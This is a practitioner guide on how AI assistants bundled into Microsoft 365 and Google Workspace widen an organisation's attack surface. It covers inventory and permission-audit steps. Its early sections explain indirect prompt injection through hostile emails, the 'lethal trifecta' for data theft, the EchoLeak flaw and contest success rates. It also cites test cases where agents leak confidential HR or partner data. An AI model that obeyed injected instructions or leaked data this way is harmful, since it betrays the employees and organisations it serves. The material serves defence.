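# How bundling AI assistants into enterprise platforms expands an organization's attack surface

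## How an AI assistant inside an office suite works, and what attack surface means

An office suite, such as Microsoft 365 or Google Workspace, is a set of workplace applications from one vendor that share accounts, storage and permissions. Each customer organization has its own separate space in the vendor's cloud, called a tenant. In recent years vendors have added assistants to these suites. An assistant is a language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, that answers requests using the organization's mail, documents, chats and calendars. Some assistants can also take actions, such as sending mail, writing files or running code, and are usually called agents.

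Microsoft released its assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, to enterprises in November 2023. *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study from inside Microsoft, reports that people in more than a million companies use it every week. An organization can acquire such a tool without deciding to buy it, because a vendor may include it in the suite's licence or default settings, a practice called bundling. Google, for example, turns on its chat assistant, the Gemini app, by default for Workspace customers.

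### One request, step by step

Suppose an employee asks the assistant to "summarize this week's mail about the merger". Microsoft's architecture documentation describes how Copilot handles such a request.

Before sending an employee's request to the language model, the software searches for relevant material, a step Microsoft calls grounding. It searches through Microsoft Graph, the service that gives the suite's applications access to the tenant's mail, files, chats and meetings. The search runs under the employee's permissions. If the legal department keeps a merger folder that the employee cannot open, the search returns nothing from it.

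This search, or retrieval, matches meaning as well as words. According to Microsoft's page on semantic indexing, the suite keeps an index that represents each piece of content as a vector, a list of numbers, and pieces with similar meanings have vectors that lie close together. A request about the merger can therefore return a message that mentions only "the acquisition". The index covers the user's mailbox, Word, PowerPoint and PDF files, notes, web pages and material that connectors bring in from other systems. Microsoft also ranks results by signals about the people a user works with, which may place a colleague's message above a stranger's. But the stranger's message is in the same mailbox and the employee is allowed to read it, so it is a legitimate search result if it discusses the merger.

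Next, the software appends the retrieved text to the employee's request and sends it all to the model. The model receives a long text made up of the vendor's standing instructions, one sentence from the employee, and passages from several messages and files by different authors.

The model then generates a reply. If the task is a plain summary, the work ends there. An agent may instead produce a tool call, a structured request for other software to do something, such as run another search or send a message. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, describes this process as a loop. The system plans, picks a tool, runs it, adds the outcome to its working text and starts again, until it has met the goal, used up its budget or refused. Each turn of the loop can bring in more text from outside.

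The software processes the reply before the employee sees it. According to Microsoft's training material, this stage includes further queries to Microsoft Graph, checks for security, compliance and privacy, and the generation of commands for the application. The application then displays the result for the employee to review. Displaying the result also affects security, because a program may contact an outside server to show a picture or a link.

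Google's suite works similarly. A component called Workspace Intelligence finds content in Gmail, Drive, Calendar and Chat and passes it to Gemini, but only if the user has permission to see it. Google also says that Gemini checks for threats before it performs an action.

### Why an email can act as a command

The weakness arises when the software joins retrieved text to the employee's request. The request is an instruction, while the emails are supposed to be material for the model to work on. Once both are in the same text, the model cannot reliably tell them apart.

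Developers have largely solved a related problem in older software, SQL injection, in which someone types a database command into a field meant for, say, a surname, and the database runs it. They use parameterised queries, which pass commands and values separately so that the database can never run a value as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025) argues that language models have no place for such a barrier. A model only predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from all the text so far. Developers label the parts of that text by source, but experiments in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) indicate that models infer who is speaking more from a passage's style than from its label.

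An attacker can exploit this by writing text that the model will treat as an instruction. The technique is called indirect prompt injection when the text reaches the model inside an email, document or web page and the attacker never interacts with the assistant. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake et al., 2023) described it some months before Copilot went on general sale. Unlike jailbreaking, in which users try to make a model break its own rules, indirect prompt injection makes the user the victim.

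In the merger example, an outsider sends the employee a message that mentions the deal and contains a passage meant for the assistant. The employee may never open the message. When the request for a summary retrieves it, the passage goes to the model along with everything else, and the model may act on it. Microsoft (2025) points out in an account of its defences that a plain text file is enough for this attack.

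The permission checks work as designed but offer no protection at this point, because they check only whether the employee may read an item, not whether its author should be able to influence what the software does next. "Confused deputy" is security engineers' long-standing term for a program that misuses its legitimate privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. Ordinary software with this flaw can be repaired. David C calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and concludes that organizations can reduce the likelihood and impact of such attacks but may never eliminate them.

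Marking untrusted passages helps somewhat. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters, labels and written warnings as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) doubt that separating instructions from data could ever be enough, because office mail is full of legitimate requests. One of their examples is a refund claim stating that the head of department has approved it. The statement may be true, and an assistant that ignored all such statements would be of little use for handling refund claims. They argue, informally, that any fixed rule strict enough to stop every such attack would also block some honest messages.

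The best public figures on how often these attacks succeed come from a contest that the testing company Gray Swan AI ran with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and government institutes in Britain and the United States. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and no model withstood every attempt. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the harmful action took place and the model's final answer gave the user no hint of it.

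These numbers are an upper bound on what a single message can do, not a forecast of real incidents. The participants could read the whole preceding conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, while an outsider writing to a company usually knows neither. Even so, half a percent is one success in 200 tries, and email costs almost nothing to send. The models in the contest also date from late 2025, and vendors have since released newer ones. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes that further training has made Gemini significantly better at disregarding injected instructions, but that this is not a problem one solves and moves on from. Gray Swan has kept running the contest, most recently in August 2026 according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which also describes a larger public bug bounty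 for the same kind of attack on agents in production. In *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks*, Microsoft advises customers to design systems on the assumption that some attacks will succeed.

### Attack surface, entry points and exit points

Security specialists describe exposure of this kind in terms of the attack surface. The glossary entry for the term at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST's *attack surface*, covers the points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to get in, have an effect or take data out. In plain words, the attack surface is the set of ways in which an attacker can send data into a system or get data out of it. (There is also a formal metric, but the plain sense is enough to follow a request through a suite.)

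An entry point is a place where data from outside enters the system, such as a mailbox, a web form or a shared folder that a supplier can write to. An exit point is a place where data can leave, such as outgoing mail, a public sharing link or the request a browser sends when it loads a picture from another site. Neither is a fault in itself, and a company needs entry points to receive orders.

The mailbox was already an entry point before assistants were added, but what a hostile message could do depended largely on a person opening an attachment, following a link or believing a lie. With an assistant, the text of the message is also input to software that holds the employee's access rights. The pane that displays the assistant's answer can become an exit point if it loads pictures or shows links that lead outside. Switching on an assistant may therefore hardly change the number of entry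 points, while the consequences of hostile text at each of them grow considerably. Dehghantanha's rule for designers is to treat mail, web pages and uploaded documents as hostile from the moment they enter the model's working text.

### Three conditions for data theft

A successful injection does not always lead to data loss. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", identified three conditions that together make data theft possible: the system has access to private data, it takes in untrusted content (text or images that an attacker could control), and it can communicate externally in a way that could send data out. When all three hold, an attacker can use instructions placed in the content to get the system to look up private data and send it to them.

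Suite assistants tend to meet all three conditions, largely because of what they are for. An assistant needs access to company mail to summarize it, so access to private data comes with the product. The same mailbox supplies untrusted content, since anyone who knows the address can write to it. Ways to send data out are hard to eliminate because, as Willison notes, an assistant can leak information to an attacker by loading an image or offering a link for the user to click, as well as by sending a message. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Willison (2025) found all three conditions in a Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw for which Microsoft had by then rolled out a fix.

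The test is useful because breaking any one of the conditions prevents the theft, even if the model still follows the attacker's instructions. In the cases Willison collected, which involve products from Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Slack and others, the vendors usually responded by blocking the route by which data could leave, which left the model's underlying weakness in place.

The three conditions apply only to data theft, and other kinds of damage do not require all three. An agent that can send mail could forward a fraudulent link to the victim's colleagues from a genuine internal address, which Microsoft lists among the possible effects of an injection. This can do harm without any private data leaving the organization. An assistant that passes Willison's test may therefore still be unsafe if it can take actions.

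### What changes when the assistant comes with the suite

A standalone chatbot, in its simplest form, can read only what a user pastes into it. An employee who wants a summary of emails about a merger has to choose the messages and copy them over. If one of them contains hidden instructions, the model may still follow those instructions, but it can reach only the private data in that conversation. An assistant built into an office suite selects the material itself, from everything the employee is able to open.

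A suite assistant differs from a standalone chatbot mainly in its connections, and the brand matters little. A chatbot that a user has linked to a mail account is in much the same position as a suite assistant, and the Gemini app can be either, depending on whether someone has connected it to Workspace. But a suite starts with most of the connections in place, because it already has the accounts, the files and the permissions, including permissions that people granted years ago with only human readers in mind. Counts and colleagues found that people use Copilot more than ChatGPT to get information, especially information specific to their company. Retrieval from internal sources is therefore a large part of how customers use the product, and switching it off would remove much of the benefit.

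The vendor and the customer each control part of the result. The vendor chooses the model, writes the standing instructions, assembles the text and decides what the application may display. The customer sets permissions, approves connectors and, where the vendor allows it, decides which features stay on. An organization would normally review these matters before buying a separate AI product, but a bundled assistant can be running before anyone has looked at them. A security or procurement lead then has to work out how the assistant has changed the organization's exposure, and which of those changes are the vendor's responsibility and which are the organization's.

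## Finding out which AI features the vendor has switched on

A security lead cannot assess an assistant that nobody knows is running, so the first step is to list the AI features in the suite, which of them are on, which employees have them, and who in the organization is responsible for each. When an organization buys an AI tool separately, it gathers most of this information during the purchase, but a bundled feature has no purchase order. The vendor can also add another feature a month after the team finishes its list.

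AI features can enter a suite in four ways: the organization moves to a higher licence tier that includes them, the vendor adds them to the organization's current tier, the vendor changes a default setting mid-contract, or employees build agents themselves. Only the first reliably shows up on invoices.

### A higher licence tier

Microsoft 365 E7 went on sale on 1 May 2026 at a list price of $99 per user per month. According to Microsoft's *Secure agentic AI for your Frontier Transformation*, it combines E5 (an existing enterprise licence with advanced security tools), Copilot, the Entra Suite (which manages identities and sign-in) and Agent 365 (a console for tracking and controlling agents).

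An upgrade like this is the easiest route to notice because somebody has to sign for it. But a company that wants the identity tools gets Copilot in the same package, and the people who approved the purchase may never have discussed what Copilot can read. Buyers should also check which of the protections are finished. When E7 went on sale, Microsoft still classed several of them as public previews, including the signals from its Defender and Purview security products that mark an agent as risky.

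Vendors can also remove features from a tier. In March 2026 Directions on Microsoft (2026), an advisory firm that follows the company, discussed Microsoft's removal of features from the basic version of Copilot and whether customers would buy full licences to get them back. An inventory should record such removals, because employees who lose a tool they relied on will look for a replacement, perhaps outside the suite.

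### An addition to a tier the organization already has

Security Copilot is an assistant for security staff that works inside Microsoft's tools for threat detection, identity, device management and data protection. In *Get ready for security agents* (2025), a notice published in November, Microsoft told E5 customers that they would get it at no extra cost, with 30 days' warning before activation. A second notice (Microsoft, 2026), published on 25 March, set the rollout for 20 April to 30 June and the warning at seven days. Customers did not have to do anything to activate it. Microsoft calls this "zero-click activation" in its FAQ, a term unrelated to zero-click attacks.

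Microsoft's page on automatic provisioning lists the default settings for Security Copilot. Its access to data from Microsoft 365 services is on, and two settings that would let Microsoft capture data from the product for human review are off. Nine administrator roles, including the global administrator and the administrator of employees' devices, automatically become owners of the new assistant. The customer has to set up and deploy each agent before it runs.

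An E5 tenant therefore automatically gained an assistant that could query sensitive security data, was open to a fairly small group of staff, and came with tools for building agents. For most companies that is a smaller change than giving Copilot to the whole workforce. But Microsoft suggests using the agents to sort suspicious emails that employees report, and an agent with that job regularly reads text written by attackers. Administrators should understand that exposure before deploying one.

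Microsoft explains less clearly how to turn the product off than how to turn it on. In the same Q&A, it told existing customers that they could delete their capacity and told everyone else that details would follow once they had the product. Administrators can restrict access through group membership. They can also cut off the Microsoft 365 data, but they then lose the features that depend on it.

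### A default that changes during the contract

Several changes in 2026 concerned the companies whose models answer Copilot requests. Anthropic became a subprocessor, a company that handles customer data on Microsoft's behalf and under Microsoft's contract. On 7 January, Microsoft turned on Claude models by default for most commercial customers. The models stayed off for tenants in the EU, the EFTA countries and the United Kingdom because Claude processing fell outside the EU Data Boundary, Microsoft's commitment to store and process European customers' data within the EU and EFTA.

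OpenAI followed in the summer. According to Microsoft's *OpenAI models will soon be available as a subprocessor* (2026), the new setting appeared on 9 July, initially off, and would turn on automatically for eligible customers on 24 July unless an administrator had chosen "No users". Berry (2026), an analyst at Directions on Microsoft, confirmed in August that this had happened and explained that Copilot requests can now go to OpenAI's own infrastructure as well as to the Microsoft-run servers that had been the default. In an affected organization, an inventory entry of "off" made on 10 July was wrong two weeks later.

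Europe's exemption from the Claude default was already weakening by then. A notice reproduced in itelio's *Anthropic Models for Copilot in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint on by Default* told some EU customers that Claude would process their Excel and PowerPoint requests outside the EU Data Boundary from 4 May unless they changed the setting. On 5 November, Lamanna (2026) announced in *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary* that the processing would move inside the boundary by the end of the year, and described the general Claude setting as disabled by default in the EU and EFTA. Nine days later, the plan had changed. Microsoft will enable the models there on 9 December for every tenant that has made no choice, according to Topedia Blog's *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary* (2026). UK tenants get the same default that day, but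 Anthropic will process their data in the United States, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude goes on by default for UK Copilot users from 9 December*.

A vendor may override a setting that an organization chose deliberately. ChangePilot's *Microsoft 365 December 2026 Updates* reports that Microsoft is retiring the option to allow Claude only inside the Office applications and moving tenants that had chosen it to "All users". Tenants that chose "No users" or named particular groups keep their settings.

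Flex routing is a harder case, because published accounts of its default conflict. When demand in Europe is high, it lets Microsoft process Copilot requests from EU and EFTA tenants, along with the mail and files retrieved for them, in the United States, Canada or Australia. Microsoft told customers that the setting was on and would take effect on 17 April 2026, according to the notice reproduced in itelio's *Enabling Flex Routing in the EU and EFTA*. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Compliance Nightmare?* (2026) reported the same, until a reader with a Dutch tenant quoted a different notice saying the default was off. ITdaily's *Microsoft keeps Copilot data within the EU by default* says Microsoft partly retreated from opt-out to opt-in. The default may also depend on how Microsoft classifies the customer, according to schneider.im's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flex Routing* (2026), with large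 companies, education and the public sector more likely to find it off.

According to Microsoft's page, flex routing is on by default for eligible tenants created after 25 March 2026. Microsoft refers older tenants to the notice they received. Because the default can differ between European tenants, an administrator has to check the setting. The administrator also has to check a separate setting, in another admin centre, for Copilot features in Microsoft's business applications and its agent-building tool.

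These changes affect which company handles the retrieved material and in which country. They don't give outsiders a new way to send text into the tenant or let the assistant open more files, but they may change how well the assistant resists hidden instructions. Models differed widely on this in the Gray Swan contest, so a change of model can raise or lower a tenant's risk, and the vendor chooses when that happens. A security test covers only the models running at the time, so its results may not hold after a change.

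Google's suite, where the Gemini app is on by default, calls for the same check of the settings.

### Agents that employees build

Employees build agents with the vendor's tools, often without telling the IT department. *Microsoft unveils 365 E7 suite & Agent 365 for AI control* (Knowles, 2026) reports figures given in March 2026 by Judson Althoff, who runs Microsoft's commercial business. He said the company could see more than 500,000 agents inside its own organization, and that tens of millions had appeared in the Agent 365 registry during two months of preview. By November, Microsoft (2026) was reporting more than 50 million agents registered since the May launch.

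These figures include agents that nobody uses, and they come from Microsoft, which sells tools for counting agents. Althoff also said that agents were producing more than 65,000 responses a day for Microsoft's employees. If that covers the same half a million agents, each responds about once every eight days on average, and many probably never run. An unused agent is still worth finding because it may keep the permissions its builder gave it long after the builder has changed jobs.

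The registry lists agents built on Microsoft's platforms, agents from Microsoft's partners and agents that developers register through an API. It lists agents on other platforms, such as Salesforce's Agentforce or Amazon Bedrock, only after an administrator connects the platform. It then shows where each agent was created, who owns it and which tools it uses. For some platforms, it also shows what people asked the agent to do and whether the agent succeeded.

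That design leaves gaps. Agents on a platform that nobody has connected will be missing. Agents that run on an employee's own computer need a separate discovery feature, and Digital Matters' *Microsoft Ignite 2026 for Small Organizations* (2026) found that this feature requires a Defender for Endpoint Plan 2 licence. A consumer chatbot open in a browser tab is unlikely to appear, as are the note-taking bots that outside guests bring to video meetings. Microsoft plans a separate report for detecting those bots in early 2027.

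Cost is another obstacle. Agent 365 on its own has a list price of $15 per user per month, or $180,000 a year for a company of 1,000 people. In November Microsoft opened basic usage figures to some subscriptions without that licence, but it reserved the premium features for customers who pay for Agent 365 or E7, so a company can have many agents without the tool that would list them properly.

### Taking the inventory

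The steps below use Microsoft's names for things, but the order works for any suite.

1. **List the licences.** Count how many employees hold each tier, and look up what the tier contains today, which may differ from what it contained at signing. Similar names can hide a large difference in reach. Microsoft describes Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat as drawing on the web, and Microsoft 365 Copilot as drawing on the web and the organization's work data.

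2. **Open the settings and write down what they show, with the date.** For Copilot this means at least the page for outside model providers, flex routing in both admin centres and the owner settings of Security Copilot. Where a setting still stands at its default, choose something explicitly, even if the choice is the same as the default. In the Claude and OpenAI changes, Microsoft switched on tenants that had expressed no preference and left an explicit "No users" alone.

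3. **Assign someone to read the vendor's change notices.** Office 365 for IT Pros argues that compliance staff need to follow Microsoft's Message Center, where these notices appear, as closely as IT staff do. The volume is considerable. ChangePilot, which sells a tool for tracking such notices, lists ten changes in its December 2026 roundup and marks four as needing action. Customers can also subscribe to updates of Microsoft's list of subprocessors. Keep copies, because notices expire and Microsoft rewrites them: the one that promised 30 days' warning for Security Copilot lapsed in February, two months before the rollout began.

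4. **Export the agent registry and look for what it lacks.** Compare it with the consoles of the other platforms where staff build agents, and with whatever device discovery the organization's licences allow. Links to outside systems belong on the list too, though judging them is a separate task.

5. **Name an owner for every entry.** The owner should be a person who knows what the feature is for and has the authority to switch it off. If nobody will take responsibility for an agent, disable it and see who complains.

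6. **Set a review date.** A quarterly review is reasonable for the whole list, but it cannot replace reading the notices. Customers had seven days' warning of Security Copilot's activation, fifteen days to decide about OpenAI's models and roughly a month for the December change to Claude. All three windows could open and close between two quarterly meetings.

A finished entry can be short: "Claude models in Copilot, on for the finance group only, checked 10 December, owner the head of finance systems, next review in March." If nobody can tell whether a feature is on, the entry should read "unknown", and somebody should have a deadline for finding out.

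### Whether a bundled assistant is safer than the alternative

A serious argument for bundling is that it gives employees an approved assistant. Without one, some will paste a contract or a customer list into a personal account with a consumer chatbot. The company then has no agreement with the provider that covers the text, no log of what left, and no way to close the account when the employee resigns. An assistant inside the suite runs under the company's accounts and contract. Lamanna writes that Microsoft does not use customer data to train foundation models when Claude runs in Copilot, and that administrators decide who may use it. Without bundling, employees might wait a year for a procurement process or use an unapproved tool instead.

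Some evidence from 2026 supports the claim that a managed assistant can meet a demanding standard. The Dutch Ministry of Justice's vendor-management office and SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch education and research institutions, reassessed Copilot's data-protection risks. *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed* (de Ranitz) reports that the four high risks from the earlier assessment had been mitigated or reduced by May 2026, and that public bodies can continue to use the product responsibly. De Ranitz works for Microsoft, but the assessors represent its customers. They did not compare Copilot with consumer tools, and they reached their conclusion by examining the product at length, which an organization can skip when a feature is on by default.

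The contract also excludes some data. Certain advanced Claude models in Copilot, such as Claude Fable 5, require Anthropic to retain data, and Topedia Blog quotes Microsoft's statement that its customer agreement does not apply to the data Anthropic stores. Microsoft leaves those models off everywhere until an administrator opts in, but an employee who sees them in the Copilot menu has no reason to suspect that different terms apply.

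A more basic problem is the suite assistant's wider access, which a hostile email can exploit whatever the promises about training data. A small firm with tidy permissions, whose staff already use personal chatbots for work, is probably better off with the bundled assistant on. A company with twenty years of carelessly shared folders could easily be better off with it off, at least until it has cleaned them up.

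The argument also depends on employees giving up consumer AI tools once they have an approved one. If they keep using both, the organization is exposed through both. It can test this by comparing traffic to consumer AI sites before and after the assistant goes live, alongside Microsoft's usage report for Copilot Chat. If the managed assistant does replace the others, that is a reason to provide one, but the organization can still check the settings first and choose when to turn it on.

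## Working out which data the assistant can reach

Once the inventory shows which assistants are on, the security lead has to find out each one's reachable data, which is everything it can retrieve under the permissions it runs with. An assistant that runs as the employee can retrieve almost anything the employee may open. Few employees could say what that includes, because they got most of their permissions indirectly.

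### How files become open to people who don't need them

In SharePoint, the part of Microsoft's suite that stores shared files, a new file normally inherits its permissions from its folder, which inherits them from its library, which inherits them from its site. This saves people from setting access file by file, but adding a group to a site also gives that group access to everything beneath it, including files that colleagues add years later. A site owner can break the inheritance by giving a folder its own permissions. If the owner later restricts access to the site, that folder's permissions don't change.

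The usual result is oversharing, which means giving more people access to a file or site than need it. *Secure and Govern Microsoft 365 Copilot*, a Microsoft presentation (Ke and Minasyan, 2026), lists the common causes as broken inheritance, sites whose privacy setting is "public", a default sharing option that covers everyone, and a built-in group called "everyone except external users". That group contains the whole workforce, though a site owner may read its name as a restriction.

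Oversharing can also start with a file in the wrong place. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) includes a test case in which the HR department has temporarily left a headcount plan, with guidance on pay, in a folder for new starters. When a user asks an agent to share everything in the folder with a colleague, the agent shares the plan too, because neither its title nor its text shows that only HR and management may read it.

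Assistants apply these permissions unchanged. Copilot searches with the employee's own permissions, and competing products do the same once a customer connects them to SharePoint. A Microsoft table comparing Copilot with the enterprise versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude shows that all four can reach an ordinary unlabelled file if the user can open it, but not otherwise. Although Microsoft is comparing its own product with rivals, it claims no advantage on this point.

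Permissions set an upper limit on the data an assistant can reach, and in practice it retrieves slightly less. According to Microsoft's documentation, the index that lets Copilot search by meaning excludes shared, delegated and archived mailboxes, and its list of file types does not include Excel workbooks. The vendor can also add new kinds of content. Microsoft has notified customers that Copilot may now draw on private communities and private events. Users still see only what they have permission to see, but the change is on by default and customers cannot turn it off. The data Copilot can reach for an employee can therefore grow even if nobody in the organization changes a permission.

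### Why exposure grows although nobody gains new rights

Vendors say that the assistant grants no new access, and they are right about an assistant that runs as the user. If every employee can open a payroll file through the assistant, they could already open it before the assistant was installed. An article on the trade site Petri, *Copilot Didn’t Overshare Your Data. Your Permissions Did*, attributes such exposure to the organization's permissions. But the potential harm also depends on how likely someone is to find the file.

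Before the assistant, an employee could find an overshared file only by knowing it existed, coming across it while browsing, or guessing a word it contained. A file on a forgotten project site was fairly safe because nobody looked there. Petri gives the example of a finance analyst who always had access to a spreadsheet of bonuses but never looked for it. The analyst asks Copilot to summarize compensation trends, and the bonuses appear in the answer.

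Search by meaning makes such accidents more likely because a question can match a file without sharing any words with it. Microsoft builds the index automatically, and customers cannot disable it, although they can exclude individual sites. In September 2025, the government of Western Australia warned its agencies that if a folder or site has the wrong permissions, Copilot could inadvertently show data to people not normally authorized to see it (WA Government, 2025).

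Files shared through company-wide links, a common kind of oversharing, are less exposed to this search. Microsoft adds such a file to the personal index of each person who has opened the link, but the link alone does not put the file in the company-wide index. A company-wide link therefore gives the assistant less to find than adding the whole workforce to a site does, though anyone who obtains the link can still open the file.

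The employees in these examples mean no harm, but if hidden instructions in an email hijack an employee's request, an outsider can direct the same search with the same permissions. The outsider probably doesn't know the company's folder names, but searching by meaning makes that less of an obstacle. An intruder with a stolen password could reach the same files, but would have to get past the sign-in checks and then spend time looking around, which security staff could notice. A hijacked request needs no sign-in because the employee has already signed in.

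A single request can also gather material from mail, chats and files. A date in a calendar, a customer's name in a chat and a price in a draft contract may each reveal little but together reveal a deal. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* tests a related failure. A user has an agent read a document cleared for an outside partner, then a confidential quarterly report, and then asks it to send the partner a summary of both. Each reading looks safe on its own, so only someone who tracks the whole session can see the breach.

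### A worked example

Suppose a firm has 1,000,000 files. One employee needs 5,000 of them for work, and 4 percent of all files, or 40,000, are open to everyone. Ignoring any overlap between the two sets, the assistant can reach 45,000 files on this employee's behalf:

5,000 + (4% × 1,000,000) = 45,000

The assistant can reach 45,000 files, nine times the 5,000 the employee needs. If the firm cuts company-wide sharing to 0.5 percent of its files, 5,000 files remain open to everyone, and the number the assistant can reach falls to 10,000, twice what the employee needs.

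Overlap would lower both totals, to a minimum of 40,000 and 5,000 if every file the employee needs is also open to everyone. The count also leaves out mail, chats and files shared with large groups but not the whole company, and it counts a lunch menu the same as a payroll file. Files open only through a company-wide link belong in a separate count, because the assistant finds them less easily.

Before the cut, 40,000 of the 45,000 files the assistant can reach are the same for every employee. An attacker who hijacks an intern's request can therefore reach much of what a manager's request would reach. Withholding the assistant only from executives would still leave those 40,000 files exposed. After the cut, half of the reachable files are specific to the employee's job, so what an attacker can reach depends much more on whose request they hijack.

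### How much oversharing there is

The 4 percent figure is invented, but it isn't unrealistically high. Years before Copilot, Security Magazine's *Employee Access to Data Leaving Companies at Risk* (2019) reported on a study in which 22 percent of folders were open to every employee.

For *SharePoint Online Access and Security Controls Need Improvement* (2026), the US Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) examined 18,353 SharePoint sites at the IRS, the US tax agency. About half relied on audit logs to show who had been given access and by whom, but the IRS did not enable those logs until October 2024, almost three years after it began moving sites to SharePoint Online. Nearly all the rest had no recorded method of controlling access.

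On three of the sites the auditors then examined closely, the IRS could not justify access for 415 of 479 authorized users. Seven sites in a sample of 20 held taxpayer or personal data that should not have been in SharePoint, and one of those contained nearly 2,000 tax return files and 725 Social Security numbers. TIGTA chose the 20 sites by judgement, so the proportions cannot be extended to the other 18,000. Missing paperwork also doesn't prove that the 415 users had no need for access. Still, the audit, which did not concern AI, shows how a large agency with strict rules can lose track of who may read what.

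Most other measurements come from companies that sell the remedy, and they count different things.

| Who measured | What the company sells | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Varonis, 2025 | Data-security software | 90% of 1,000 organizations had sensitive files exposed to all employees through Copilot, with more than 25,000 exposed folders on average |
| Concentric AI, January to June 2025 | Data-security software | 57% of the records that customers shared company-wide contained sensitive information |
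| Cyera, undated | Data-security software | More than 23,000 sensitive files open to every employee in a typical environment |

The similar figures from Varonis' *2025 State of Data Security Report* (2025) and Cyera's *Announcing the Copilot Risk Report* aren't directly comparable, because one counts folders and the other counts files, and a folder can hold thousands of files. The percentage in Concentric AI's *Data Risk Report* (2025) covers only records that organizations had already shared with everyone. At that rate, about 22,800 of the invented firm's 40,000 open files would contain something sensitive. Concentric AI also excluded values below 1,000 because it assumed those customers had already fixed the problem, which raises its averages.

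Concentric AI also says that Copilot accessed almost three million sensitive records per organization in six months, during an average of a little over 3,000 interactions with users. That is nearly a thousand records per interaction, which is hard to believe as it stands. The company doesn't define "accessed", and the number may include records that Copilot could have used but never returned.

These studies measure exposure, and there is less evidence of actual harm. HRD's *AI governance gap exposes sensitive Microsoft 365 data* describes a survey of more than 850 IT and security leaders by ShareGate, which sells tools for managing Microsoft 365. It found that 29 percent of organizations said AI tools had already brought up sensitive internal data that should not have been accessible, most commonly customer records, and another 8 percent did not know. Respondents could report only what they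 had noticed and may not have disclosed everything, so the true share could be higher or lower. Together, the vendors' figures are a good reason for an organization to audit its own tenant, but they cannot replace the results of that audit.

### Whose permissions an agent uses

An agent may run under a shared service account or with the permissions of the person who built it, rather than those of the employee who asks. Either arrangement can give users data they could not open themselves, so the vendors' assurance about existing permissions is incomplete.

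A service account is a login that belongs to a program. If a company connects an agent to its contract archive through a service account that can read every contract, the archive receives the same login whether a salesperson or the head of legal is asking. The archive's own permission checks can't distinguish between them, so the software between the user and the archive has to check what each user may read, and it may not do so. *AGL-1* (2026), a proposed design for governing AI in companies, observes that many enterprise retrieval systems start out ranking documents by relevance alone. It calls for checking at each retrieval whether the current user or agent may use the document for the purpose at hand, and for logging the identity, the decision and the sources. If the log names only the service account, an investigator cannot tell from it which employee received a contract.

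Varonis reviewed companies that use Salesforce, a system for customer records, and reports that every company had at least one account that could export all of the company's Salesforce data. One in ten accounts could do this. Varonis also found service accounts that could reach all of that data through an agent.

The permissions of an agent's maker are easier to overlook, because the maker may be anyone in the company. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's software for building agents, makers can use their own credentials to connect a tool to another system. Microsoft (2026) warns in a list of common mistakes that "every user of the agent inherits the maker's permissions".

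The motive is usually convenience. Duffy (2026) explained on Microsoft's support forum that colleagues needed answers from ServiceNow, a system for handling IT requests, but had no access of their own. Duffy had read-only access, considered that sufficient, and found the setting that made the agent use that access for everyone. That may have been reasonable for the ServiceNow data. The same setting on an agent built by a payroll manager and connected to the payroll system would let any colleague look up salaries.

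An attacker benefits in the same way, because hostile text that reaches such an agent through its least privileged user can make the agent use the maker's access to every system the maker connected. Some agents don't require sign-in, so anyone who has the link can question them. Microsoft describes a help-desk agent linked to a company database, whose maker turned off sign-in because the agent was only for internal use.

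Published accounts disagree about whose credentials a Copilot Studio tool uses by default. Microsoft wrote in February that tools use the end user's credentials by default and that makers see a warning if they switch, but the same article says the maker's credentials are the default for certain tools. TechNadu's *How Microsoft Copilot Studio Creator Permissions Expand the Blast Radius* says the maker's credentials are the default for a tool's connection. Microsoft's documentation says only that makers may choose either unless an administrator restricts them. An administrator should therefore check which credentials each tool on each agent uses.

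The restriction has a general release date of 25 August 2026 and is off by default, according to a notice that itelio reproduces. Microsoft warns that turning it on will cause scheduled agents to fail, because they run with no user present to sign in. *Secure Authentication for Autonomous Agents in Copilot Studio*, a practitioner's guide, accepts stored credentials for background agents and advises governing access to them as for any service account. In practice, that means using a separate account that can open only what the job needs and making a named person responsible for it. An agent that runs on an employee's own account gains further access whenever that employee joins another project.

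### Auditing the reachable data

The audit compares the data people need with the data the assistant can retrieve for them. It usually takes two people, one who can read permission reports and one who knows which files would cause harm if the wrong people saw them.

1. **Run the sharing reports.** Microsoft's permission report covers SharePoint sites and employees' personal OneDrive storage, up to about a million sites according to Ke and Minasyan. It shows broken inheritance, sharing links and use of the "everyone except external users" group. Sort the results by the number of people with access. Microsoft's *Assess and Remediate Data Oversharing for Copilot Readiness* also recommends separate assessments of the sites that hold the most sensitive material, so that the team doesn't treat every overshared document as equally urgent.

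2. **Find out whose permissions each agent uses.** Take the list of agents from the inventory and record the identity behind every connection. Microsoft publishes ready-made queries for its Defender product that find agents running on their maker's credentials, agents shared with the whole organization and agents whose owner's account is disabled. For a maker or service account, write down what that account can open in each connected system. An agent that combines wide sharing with a powerful account belongs near the top of the repair list.

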